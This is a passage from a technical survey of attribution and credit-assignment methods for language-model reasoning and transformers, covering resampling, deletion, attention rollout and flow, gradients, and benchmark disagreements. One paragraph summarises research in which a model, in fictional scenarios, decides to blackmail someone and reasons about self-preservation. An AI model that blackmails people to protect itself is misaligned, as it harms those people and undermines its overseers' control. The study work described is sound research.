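Written reasoning is well suited to such tests, because a researcher can edit the text and run the model again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, give a useful example. They asked a reasoning model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four and got 20. In sentence 13 of its reasoning, it suggested converting the number to decimal instead. It then worked out that the number is 419,430 and arrived at the correct answer, 19. (The leading 6 is 110 in binary, so it needs only three digits.)

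A researcher could test the importance of sentence 13 in three ways.

| Intervention | Later text | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence and re-score the rest | Stays the same | How much less probable is the later text without the sentence? |
| Block attention to the sentence | Stays the same | How much do later predictions depend on reading the sentence? |
| Sample new continuations from that point | The model writes it again | What would the model have answered after a different step? |

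The first two interventions measure relevance but can't measure credit, because they keep the answer and the rest of the text fixed, so the reward can't change. They may also miss why sentence 13 matters. Once the decimal conversion is in the text, the model can follow the arithmetic without the sentence that proposed it, but it might never have started the conversion without that sentence.

### Estimating credit by sampling

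VinePPO, a training method by Kazemnejad and colleagues, comes closest to measuring credit. It samples K continuations from each point between two steps and averages their scores. A step's advantage is the change in this average from before the step to after it.

If four of nine continuations succeed from just before a step and seven of nine from just after it, the estimate is 7/9 − 4/9 ≈ 0.33.

The method's default of nine continuations at each point gives noisy estimates. If the true value is 0.5 at both points, the difference has a standard error of 0.24, so an estimated difference of 0.33 could easily be chance. The noise matters less in training, because the estimates are right on average for any K and the errors cancel over many responses. Measuring one step's credit with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 200 continuations at each point. A response of 144 sentences, the average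 in Bogdan and colleagues' data, would need about 29,000.

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the estimates against averages of 256 continuations. Between 70% and 90% of the estimates were within 0.05 of those averages, compared with at most 65% for the learned value network that PPO uses. Most of the accurate sampled estimates must come from points where the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. When the true value is 0.5, nine samples can't produce an estimate within 0.05 of it, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. For most of training, the value network also did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

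The extra sampling made each training iteration up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. Even so, the larger model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in a third. The two methods differ only in how they estimate values, so this is fairly direct evidence that better credit estimates help. *TPPO* (2026) aims for a similar benefit without the extra samples by improving the learned value function.

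Returning to an earlier point in a text is also not exact, because VinePPO feeds the partial text to the model again, and computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effects on school mathematics problems. The test compared the chosen token with the runner-up at points where the model's top two candidates were close in probability, usually with four continuations for each.

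Two identical runs from the model's saved internal state gave a token's credit a different sign (positive, negative or zero) in 9–23% of cases. Feeding the text in again instead raised this rate by another 14–28 percentage points. All the runs used the same random seeds, so these figures exclude ordinary sampling noise. Most of the changes were to or from zero, and they roughly cancelled on average, so they probably don't harm training. They do make lists of "critical" tokens unreliable, because the two procedures often selected noticeably different tokens. The differences vanished when Matteson used software that always does the arithmetic in the same order.

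### Resampling whole sentences

Bogdan and colleagues used sampling to explain individual responses. They took ten competition problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25–75% of the time, and studied one correct and one incorrect response to each. For every sentence, they sampled 100 continuations starting just before it and 100 starting just after it, then compared the final answers. From the first set, they kept only continuations whose first sentence clearly differed in meaning from the original. Their method therefore compares a step with a different step, whereas the advantage compares it with the model's average behaviour.

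The importance score is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers, which is zero if the answers have the same distribution and grows as they differ. It doesn't distinguish sentences that help from sentences that hurt. Suppose all the incorrect continuations give the same wrong answer. If a sentence raises the share of correct answers from 20% to 70%, the divergence is about 0.53. The divergence is the same if the sentence lowers the share from 80% to 30%, although the credit is 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. A shift from one wrong answer to another also counts as important, even though it doesn't affect the reward.

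*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance as its advantage, which it calculates in two ways. The first uses how often the continuations reach the correct answer, and measures credit. The second uses how often they reach the model's original answer, and shows which steps led to that answer, whether or not it was correct.

Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer most, and calculations affected it less. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, gave calculations the highest scores. That test underrates plans because a plan helps only after the model has carried it out. In the binary-digits problem, the share of correct continuations fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13, but the older test did not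 detect this change.

### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also examined whether attention can be used to identify the important sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention that each sentence received from later sentences, leaving out the nearest ones. Some heads, which they called "receiver heads", concentrated their attention on a few sentences. Heads that did this in one half of the problems tended to do so in the other half too (r = 0.67).

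The 16 strongest receiver heads tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between heads. But randomly chosen heads had a correlation of 0.45. Much of the agreement is therefore not specific to receiver heads. Position may explain part of it. Attention late in a response is spread over more sentences, which lowers the scores of later sentences, but those sentences are also closer to all the text that follows them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues mostly left these effects uncorrected, though they found no reason in exploratory checks to change their findings.

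As a third measure, they blocked attention to a sentence in every layer and head and recorded how much the model's predictions changed in later sentences. The table shows how similarly the three measures ranked the sentences, averaged over the 20 responses.

| Measures | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocking | 0.19 | 0.10–0.28 |
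| Blocking and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Blocking and resampling, nearby sentences only | 0.34 | 0.27–0.40 |

Attention and resampling agree consistently but weakly. Their correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 responses, but a correlation of 0.22 means they put only about 57% of sentence pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Sampling noise lowers the correlation, and the methods also measure different effects. Blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect on later text, while resampling includes effects that pass through other sentences. Across all distances, blocking and resampling agreed with each other no better than attention agreed with either, so low agreement with one of them doesn't prove that attention is wrong.

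None of these correlations compares attention with credit, because the resampling score here measures whether later sentences still appear, not whether the answer is correct. The averages by sentence type are more informative on that point. Plans and second thoughts scored high on both attention and effect on the answer. Sentences that check earlier work also got a lot of attention but had little effect on the answer. A model may keep attending to a check that only confirmed the answer it was already going to give.

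### Deleting steps and re-scoring the text

Resampling is expensive, so Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keep the original text and delete parts of it. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the prompt and response into units, usually paragraphs, and deletes one unit at a time. It then runs the model on the remaining text and records Sₜ, the average log probability of the tokens in each later unit t. It fits a linear model to the results:

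Sₜ = γₜ + Σⱼ βⱼₜIⱼ,

where Iⱼ is 1 if the earlier unit j is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient βⱼₜ is the effect of unit j on unit t.

When each run deletes only one unit, the model fits exactly, and βⱼₜ is the drop in Sₜ when unit j is missing. If deleting a step lowers the average log probability of a later step from −0.2 to −0.5, the coefficient is 0.3. One run per unit is enough to measure its effects on everything that follows.

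Deleting one sentence at a time misses the effect of information that appears twice. In the binary-digits problem, sentence 32 ends with the result 419,430 and sentence 33 repeats it. Suppose a later sentence has an average log probability of −0.1 if at least one of these sentences is present and −2.1 if both are missing. Deleting one of them changes nothing, so both coefficients are zero, although deleting both lowers the log probability by 2. A random pair of deletions will rarely remove both copies of a fact, and when Wei and colleagues added such pairs, the results improved only slightly.

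The evaluation of AttriCoT used four reasoning models and five datasets covering school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. The test deletes the units that a method ranks highest, up to 20% of the preceding text, and measures how far the log probability of the later text falls. The table gives the scores for school mathematics, where higher is better. AttriCoT and the other methods each have several versions. The table shows the single-deletion version of AttriCoT and, for each model, the best version of every other method.

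| Method | Llama 8B, distilled | Qwen 14B, distilled | Qwen3 8B, distilled | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Thought Anchors' masking | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking a language model for a ranking | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Attention-based variant | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

AttriCoT outperformed Thought Anchors' masking in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The gain was usually between 10% and 20%, but it was close to zero on the logic puzzles, where the one loss occurred.

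This doesn't show that deleting a step works better than blocking attention to it, because Wei and colleagues also deleted sentences when they implemented Thought Anchors. The two methods differ in how they measure the effect. AttriCoT measures the probability of the text that the model actually wrote, while Thought Anchors measures the change in all the predicted probabilities. The test also measures the probability of the original text, so it favours AttriCoT.

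The attention-based variant was meant to reduce computation by using one full run of the model instead of one per unit. It sets the attention weights on a unit to zero in a single layer, rescales the other weights, and passes the result through a shortened version of the network. The choice of layer could more than double the score, but even with the best layer for each model, the scores were only a third to a half of AttriCoT's.

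The variant's low scores show how much an intervention in one layer can miss. By that layer, the vectors at other positions may already contain information from the deleted unit, and the variant leaves those vectors unchanged. The scores don't directly measure how well raw attention would do, because the variant uses value vectors as well as weights.

### Unnatural text and steps that return

Deleting a step can leave later sentences referring to a result that is no longer there. Blocking attention to the step leaves the text intact but, as in FlowTracer's masking test, increases the attention weights on everything else. In both cases, the model may respond to the unusual input as well as to the missing information.

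In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of adding sentences to a model's reasoning, using fictional scenarios in which the model may decide to blackmail someone. The added sentences expressed doubt or ethical concerns, for example. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other responses had little effect on the decision. When they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the same meaning, the effect was much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely. So if a handwritten edit has no effect, that is weak evidence that the step doesn't matter.

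When a researcher removes a sentence from a model's reasoning, the same idea often reappears a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the response. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. After only one round of resampling, all types of sentence had seemed about equally important, presumably because the removed ideas kept returning.

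Removing and resampling a step once measures its credit relative to the model's usual behaviour, while repeating this until the idea stops reappearing measures its credit relative to never having the idea. If the model would have had the same idea two sentences later, writing it now deserves little credit by the first measure but may deserve credit for the whole reward by the second. The same problem arises with an agent that takes the key 99% of the time.

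Credit can also be spread across so many sentences that removing any one of them doesn't reveal it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model misleading hints on 40 multiple-choice questions, then copied growing portions of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The model's tendency to give the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the whole text, with no single sentence responsible for most of the change.

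### Attention to an inserted message

Adding text allows a more direct comparison between attention and behaviour. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* tested five messages on a 4-billion-parameter model whose command-line tool always failed. After at least five failed attempts, the researchers inserted a message and observed whether the model gave up. They measured each message's share of attention in one late layer.

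| Message | Words | Share of attention | Model gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical advice, impersonal | 24 | 0.25 | 8% |
| Technical advice, first person | 30 | 0.30 | 12% |
| Reassurance, first person | 36 | 0.43 | 36% |
| Reassurance, impersonal | 42 | 0.47 | 14% |
| First-person reassurance, words scrambled | 36 | 0.55 | 8% |

The scrambled message got the most attention and had no effect. The researchers conclude that attention follows how surprising the words are. Length is a simpler explanation for the four readable messages, since attention is totaled over all the words in a message and each longer message got more. Length doesn't explain why the scrambled message got more attention than the first-person reassurance, because both contain the same words.

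The samples are small, with 50 tasks per message and only 36 tasks for the attention figures. In the largest effect, the model gave up on 18 tasks, compared with 4 without a message. The message that worked also included "You can stop if you want", which is more direct than the impersonal version and may explain some of the difference.

The comparison shows that ranking messages by attention would have picked the wrong one. It does not show that attention played no part in the model's response to the first-person message. The model presumably had to attend to that message to act on it, and blocking attention to it would test this.

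### Removing attention heads

Some researchers remove an attention head to see whether the model gets worse. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found that a natural way to program this doesn't remove a head at all. After the heads in a layer have computed their outputs, the network mixes them. Suppose two heads output 2 and 1, and the mixing step produces their sum, 3, and their difference, 1. Removing the first head should change its output to 0 before the mixing, which gives 1 and −1. The faulty code instead sets the first mixed number to 0, which gives 0 and 1 and removes part of both heads' contributions.

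Huang compared the two versions on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, using a task in which the model repeats a sequence of four words. The measured effects of the heads were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. On a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001. The disagreement came from a programming error and doesn't mean that removing heads is unreliable in general. With the correct code, the rankings from two halves of the examples had a correlation of 0.97.

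Accuracy can also hide the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small got 0% on an arithmetic task, so removing a head could not lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% on the copying task, where removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the correct answer.

Zeroing the outputs of the five heads that mattered most on one half of the copying examples lowered this log probability by an average of 0.41 on the other half. Zeroing random heads lowered it by 0.03, and zeroing heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.05. But a larger run gave no clear evidence that the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. Some of the effect may be general damage, because setting a head's output to zero gives later layers an input they never received in training.

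Bogdan and colleagues compared removing receiver heads with removing other heads from the same layers. The intact model solved 64% of the problems. With 256 of its 1,920 heads removed, it solved 49% if they were receiver heads and 53% if they were other heads, a difference that could be due to chance. With 512 removed, it solved 28% and 37% respectively, a statistically significant difference. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but this became clear only when more than a quarter of all heads were removed. The result also doesn't show that the sentences receiver heads attend to are the important ones, since a head can matter for other reasons.

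### Matched controls for steps

A deletion test in *ATTNPO* (2026) gave a better result for attention. The researchers searched for the attention head that best separated essential from redundant steps in labelled examples. On competition problems, they then deleted either the 30% of reasoning steps that this head scored highest or the 30% it scored lowest, and told the model to finish. Deleting the high-scoring steps lowered the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct, while deleting the low-scoring ones made little difference. Because the model writes a new answer, the reward can change, so this test comes closer to measuring credit than re-scoring a fixed text does.

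The result applies to a head that the researchers selected using labels, and the steps may differ in more than their attention scores. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) scores spans of reasoning with its own intervention and reports that longer spans tended to be more important, with a correlation of magnitude 0.56. If the selected head also favours long steps, deleting its top 30% of steps removes more text. As with FlowTracer's masking test, a fairer comparison would use matched controls, here low-scoring steps of similar length and position.

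## Attribution measures that correct or replace raw attention

Deleting or resampling every step of a long response takes many runs of the model. An attribution measure that needs only one or two runs uses much less compute. Some of these measures start from the attention weights and add information the weights leave out, such as the value vectors, the earlier layers or the output being explained. Others score the input directly, without using the attention weights.

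### Measuring what a weight carries

Norm-weighted attention takes account of the vector that each weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, score what position j contributes to position i as

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖,

where f(xⱼ) is the value vector after the linear map that the head applies to its output, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

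In the earlier three-step example, the weights are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and the values are 0.1, 2.0 and −4.0, so the scores are 0.07, 0.50 and 0.20. The first step has the largest weight but the smallest score. The third step gets a positive score although it lowers the output, because the score is a length and has no sign. Like the additive contributions, the scores depend on an arbitrary zero point.

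Kobayashi and colleagues tested the measure on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. At the marker that separates passages, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the large weights there contributed little to the output, as is usual for an attention sink. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. More common words also had shorter vectors, but attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

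They then tested a German-to-English translation model, pairing each English word with the German word that had the highest score and comparing the pairs with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8% with raw weights to 25.0% with norm-weighted ones when they matched the English word the model had just read, and from 47.7% to 41.4% when they matched the word it was about to write. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, agreement with human alignments shows plausibility rather than faithfulness, so the BERT results are better evidence that the correction describes the network.

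Researchers still use norm weighting on newer models. In their 2026 study of number lists, Chowdhury and colleagues multiplied each head's norm-weighted attention by that head's measured effect on the answer. In the earlier example, where the model repeats the step from 417 to 409, the five highest-scoring positions included both numbers, whereas a map of the retrieving head alone would miss the 417.

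Chowdhury and colleagues also checked the scores by swapping the key vectors of 417 and 409, which should redirect attention towards the wrong difference, the +6 that leads up to 417. The swap made the wrong answer more probable and the right answer less probable, but the right answer was still the more probable of the two. The keys at those two positions therefore influenced which difference the model used but didn't fully determine it.

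### Rollout and flow through two layers

Norm weighting corrects one layer at a time. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back through several layers to the original input. Both average the heads in each layer and then mix in the residual connection by assuming that it carries half of the information:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

W holds the layer's attention weights, and I is the identity matrix, in which each position attends only to itself. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer to the first.

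In the earlier key-and-door network, the final position (the door) attends mostly to the empty room, because the first layer has copied information about the key to the room's position. The table gives weights that fit this pattern, in the order pickup, room, door.

| Layer and position | Attention weights | After mixing in the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, pickup | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
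| Layer 1, room | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Layer 1, door | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Layer 2, door | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |

To get the rollout for the door, we multiply the weights along each path and add up the paths that end at the same input:

- pickup: 0.05 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.265
- room: 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.295
- door: 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.440

The second layer's raw weight on the room is eight times its weight on the pickup. Rollout gives the two nearly equal scores, a large improvement, but the room still scores higher. Even if the first-layer head copied from the pickup with a weight of 1, the room would keep half of whatever reaches it, because the formula always leaves at least half with the position itself. In a real network, the residual connection may carry much more or much less than half.

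Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from the door back to each input. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For the pickup, the three paths carry 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10, a total of 0.55. The room gets 0.50 and the door 0.55, so flow does rank the pickup above the room. The three flows add up to 1.60, more than 1, because each is calculated as if the other two were not using the pipes. FlowTracer also follows attention along paths, but it multiplies shares as rollout does.

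Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared each measure with gradients and with the effect of blanking out each word. They also tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews. The table gives average rank correlations, with all attention measures taken at the last layer.

| Measure | Blanking out, verb task | Gradients, verb task | Gradients, film reviews |
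|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Rollout and flow clearly beat the last layer's raw weights on the verb task. But the first layer's raw weights had a correlation of 0.69 with blanking out, so using them would have worked about as well. On film reviews, all three measures were close to useless by this test.

These models had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that with one, both measures favour early tokens. Suppose that in each of two layers, three positions spread their attention equally over every position they can see. Rollout for the last position then gives 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so the first position scores higher than the second only because more paths lead to it. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) rescales flow by position so that equal weights everywhere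 would give equal scores. A reward predictor with a causal mask would need a similar correction before anyone could compare its scores for early and late steps.

### Whether attention flow gives Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a group's payoff among its members. Each member's share is the amount it adds to the payoff when it joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join. If v(S) is the payoff of a group S, member i adds v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) when it joins. The shares add up to the whole payoff, a member who never adds anything gets zero, and members who always add the same amount get equal shares. Li and colleagues use this rule to assign credit to actions.

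Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow has these properties if the members are all positions in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through the chosen positions. They calculate the maximum flow once for the whole network, so blocking one position removes only its own flow. Each position therefore adds the same amount, whatever order the positions are added in.

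Metzger and colleagues objected that positions in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In the key-and-door example, the pickup alone can receive a flow of 0.55 and the room alone 0.50, but together they can receive only 0.65, so the pickup adds less when the room is already in the group. Recalculating the maximum flow for every group gives Shapley values of 0.30 for the pickup, 0.25 for the room and 0.45 for the door, which differ from the separate flows.

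Calculating the flow once is also ambiguous because the maximum flow is often not unique, as Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) point out in *Generalized Attention Flow*. In the example, the largest total flow to all three inputs is 1, but the pickup's share can be anything from 0.05 to 0.55, with the other inputs receiving the rest. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a small penalty that keeps each flow away from zero and from its limit. This leaves exactly one solution, and they prove that the resulting flows are Shapley values.

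The proof is correct but guarantees very little, because if a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' scores, every member adds exactly its own score, and any set of scores consists of Shapley values. Metzger and colleagues compute a separate flow for each token, define the payoff as the sum, and call the result trivial. With a payoff defined this way, the raw weights 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 are Shapley values too. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out raw weights by assuming that an absent token's weight goes to the others, an adjustment they don't make for flow. They also acknowledge that total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct.

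### Adding the output and its sign

Rollout and flow give the same map whichever output a researcher wants to explain. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" is also the map for "dog". Gradients can separate the two, because they measure how much a particular output y would change if a weight changed. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine weights and gradients in each layer as

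Ā = average over heads of max(0, α × ∂y/∂α).

They start with the identity matrix as R and update it layer by layer with R ← R + ĀR.

In the three-step example, the gradient for each weight is the step's value, so multiplying weight by gradient gives the additive contributions 0.07, 0.50 and −0.20. The formula replaces −0.20 with zero, so a step that lowered the prediction looks the same as one that had no effect. With a single head, explaining −y instead of y would reveal the negative contribution, giving 0, 0 and 0.20. In deeper networks, removing negative terms at every layer also hides cases where one step blocks another step's negative effect.

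*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, replaces the weight α in this product with a relevance score. The score comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the output and passes relevance back through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit with relevance 0.9 received contributions of 2 and 1, its inputs get 0.6 and 0.3. The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With the same relevance and contributions of 100 and −99, the inputs would get 90 and −89.1. The method rescales the scores at residual connections to prevent this. It then multiplies the relevance by the gradient, drops negative products, and combines the layers as in rollout.

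The test of the method used 50,000 photographs and a transformer that classifies images. Between 10% and 90% of the pixels were deleted, starting with those ranked highest, and the model's accuracy was averaged over these levels. A good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly, so a lower average is better. The average was 24.0% with raw attention, 20.1% with rollout and 17.0% with the method. Using the method on the last layer alone gave 18.0%, so most of its advantage over raw attention came from relevance and gradients, and little came from tracing attention through the layers.

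### The case for scoring the input directly

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that researchers might as well leave out attention and use input attribution methods, such as gradients. They observe that most papers in the dispute over attention want to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. Input attribution methods are designed for this purpose and usually follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes only one point in it. Jain and Wallace judged attention partly by its agreement with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone would not use the gradients in the first place. Computing them takes one extra backward pass through the network.

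A simple version is gradient × input, which multiplies each word's vector xᵢ by the gradient of the output f with respect to that vector:

∇f(x) · xᵢ.

Scoring an input by the gradient at its actual value fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose a prediction rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. At an input of 1 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no score although it produced the whole prediction. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input, then multiply this average by the difference between the two. With a baseline of 0, the average gradient and the difference are both 1, so the input correctly gets a score of 1. P2T's token scores also use a neutral baseline, but take the gradient only at the actual input.

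Some later results favour keeping attention in the calculation. In work by Ding and colleagues, cited by Bastings and Filippova, gradients matched words in translation better than attention did, but Kobayashi and colleagues' best norm-weighted result beat that gradient method. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that their attention-based explanations beat two gradient methods and word deletion, but they had changed and retrained the classifiers, and their best rankings also used gradients. With one common kind of attention and no retraining, deleting the top-ranked word changed 8.4% of decisions when they ranked words by attention weight, 8.2% when they used the gradient of the weight, and 11.7% when they used the product of the two.

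Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular method, and they accept that studying what attention heads do is worthwhile. They also concede that one score per word can explain a deep network only in a narrow sense. For example, in a task where either of two keys opens a door, separate scores for the keys would not show that one can replace the other.

### How often the sign is wrong

The faithfulness violation test applies the same check to all these measures. Liu and colleagues remove the token with the largest absolute score and count a violation if the token had affected the model's confidence in the opposite direction to its score. The table shows how often this happened. The simple models have a single attention mechanism, and the two transformers answer questions about pictures.

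| Measure | Simple attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Norm-weighted attention | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Rollout | – | 43.4% |
| Attention × gradient, one layer | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Relevance propagation with gradients | – | 26.5% |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | – | 21.2% |
| Gradient × input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
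| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |

In the transformers, raw attention, norm-weighted attention and rollout were barely better than random scores. Gradient-weighted attention did best, but still gave the wrong direction of effect in about a fifth of cases. Gradient × input, which doesn't use attention, did worse than random, and this weakens the case for abandoning attention. It had done well in the simple models, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it did worse in the transformers because they are deeper. When the researchers added layers to the simple models, violations rose for almost every measure.

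Both the sign and the size of the gradient help correct raw attention. On restaurant and shop reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%. Multiplying the weights by only the gradient's sign lowered the rate to 16%, using only its size lowered it to 15%, and using both lowered it to 2%. Size alone probably helps because the tokens with the largest effects usually support the class that the model chose.

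The test also examines only one token per input. Gradient-weighted attention removes negative products, so it never shows that a token lowered a prediction. It does well on the test because the token it ranks highest usually raised the prediction. That is useful, but a researcher looking for the step where an agent threw away its key needs a measure that shows negative effects.

### Why deletion benchmarks disagree

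Most of the comparisons so far delete highly ranked tokens and measure how the prediction changes. In 2025, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht used this approach to compare 14 measures on transformers that classify text. They masked the top 10% to 90% of tokens and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class, with a larger average fall indicating a better measure.

| Measure | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Yelp | Amazon | News |
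|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Relevance propagation with gradients | 0.399 | 0.355 | 0.411 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
| Flow with attention × gradient | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

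The last row is their own method, which scored best of the 14 on every dataset except Yelp. Rollout was worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, although it had been better on photographs and on the verb task. These models are encoders, in which every token can attend to every other, so the ranking may not hold for current language models that generate text under a causal mask.

Part of the disagreement comes from which tokens a benchmark deletes. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the tokens each method ranked highest in long film reviews, rollout and integrated gradients scored almost the same. When they masked the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little harm, the probability fell by 0.123 with rollout and 0.026 with integrated gradients. Rollout evidently ranked some decisive words near the top and others near the bottom.

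The result of a deletion test also depends on how many steps are deleted. Suppose either a brass or a steel key opens the door, and a reward predictor outputs 1 if the episode includes at least one key and 0 otherwise. One measure ranks the steps brass key, steel key, blue tile, and another ranks them brass key, blue tile, steel key. Deleting only the top step leaves the prediction at 1 under both rankings, so the measures tie. Deleting the top two steps lowers the prediction to 0 under the first ranking but leaves it at 1 under the second.

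Which method does better can also depend on what a benchmark measures. Liu and colleagues measured how much confidence their transformers lost when they kept only the top tokens, and integrated gradients did better than raw attention (0.139 against 0.150, where lower is better). When they removed the top tokens instead, raw attention did better (0.136 against 0.120, where higher is better) and also lowered accuracy more.

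Even the method of deletion can reverse a result. In the three-step example, the first step has the highest raw attention weight. If we set that weight to zero and leave the others alone, the output falls from 0.37 to 0.30, so the positive score has the right sign. If the softmax redistributes that weight among the other steps, the output rises to 1.00, and the same score counts as a violation. Bastings and Filippova add that a prediction may change because the model was not trained on such damaged inputs. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three ways of removing a token to reduce this second problem.

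No single benchmark score is enough to determine which measure is most faithful. For a reward predictor, the choice of which steps to delete should depend on what the researcher wants to know. Removing the highest-scoring steps is a sensible way to test which steps the predictor needs. To check whether a few steps are enough for the prediction, the researcher has to keep only those steps.

### The same formula with a different payoff

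Even a perfect measure of relevance would describe the predictor, not the environment. The Shapley value makes this difference easy to calculate, because the same formula applies to both and only the payoff changes.

In the earlier case, every agent that picked up the key had first stepped on a blue tile, and the predictor learned to use only the tile. If the payoff is the predicted reward, a record with the tile has a payoff of 1 and a record without it has a payoff of 0, whether or not the key is there, so the tile's Shapley value is 1 and the key's is 0. If the payoff is the reward that the environment gives, only taking the key matters, so the key's value is 1 and the tile's is 0.

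Both calculations are exact, but they give opposite answers. Correcting attention weights for vector length, depth and sign can at best bring them closer to the first answer. Getting the second answer requires changing what the agent does in the environment.

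## What people conclude from attention maps

Most people who look at an attention map infer what the model was doing from what the map highlights, without running experiments on the model. For game-playing agents, the map usually shows the weights at a single moment as bright and dark areas over the screen. Researchers call such pictures saliency maps. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists attention as one of three ways to produce them, alongside gradients and changes to parts of the input image.

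### An Atari agent with an attention bottleneck

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) introduced an agent whose attention maps were meant to show how it plays. An image network turns each frame of an Atari game into a grid of 27 × 20 positions, each with a key vector and a value vector. The recurrent network that chooses the actions sends four queries to this grid and receives four sums of the value vectors, weighted by attention. All its information about the current frame comes from these sums. On a scale where 100% is human performance, the agent's median score over 57 games was 407%, compared with 284% for a strong agent without attention.

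In most games, the weights fell on the player, enemies, power-ups and the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, attention moved along the maze paths ahead of the character, and Mott and colleagues concluded that the agent scans possible routes for ghosts. In Space Invaders, attention stayed on a spot on each side of the ship, which they call "trip wires", and the ship moved away when a bullet crossed one of them.

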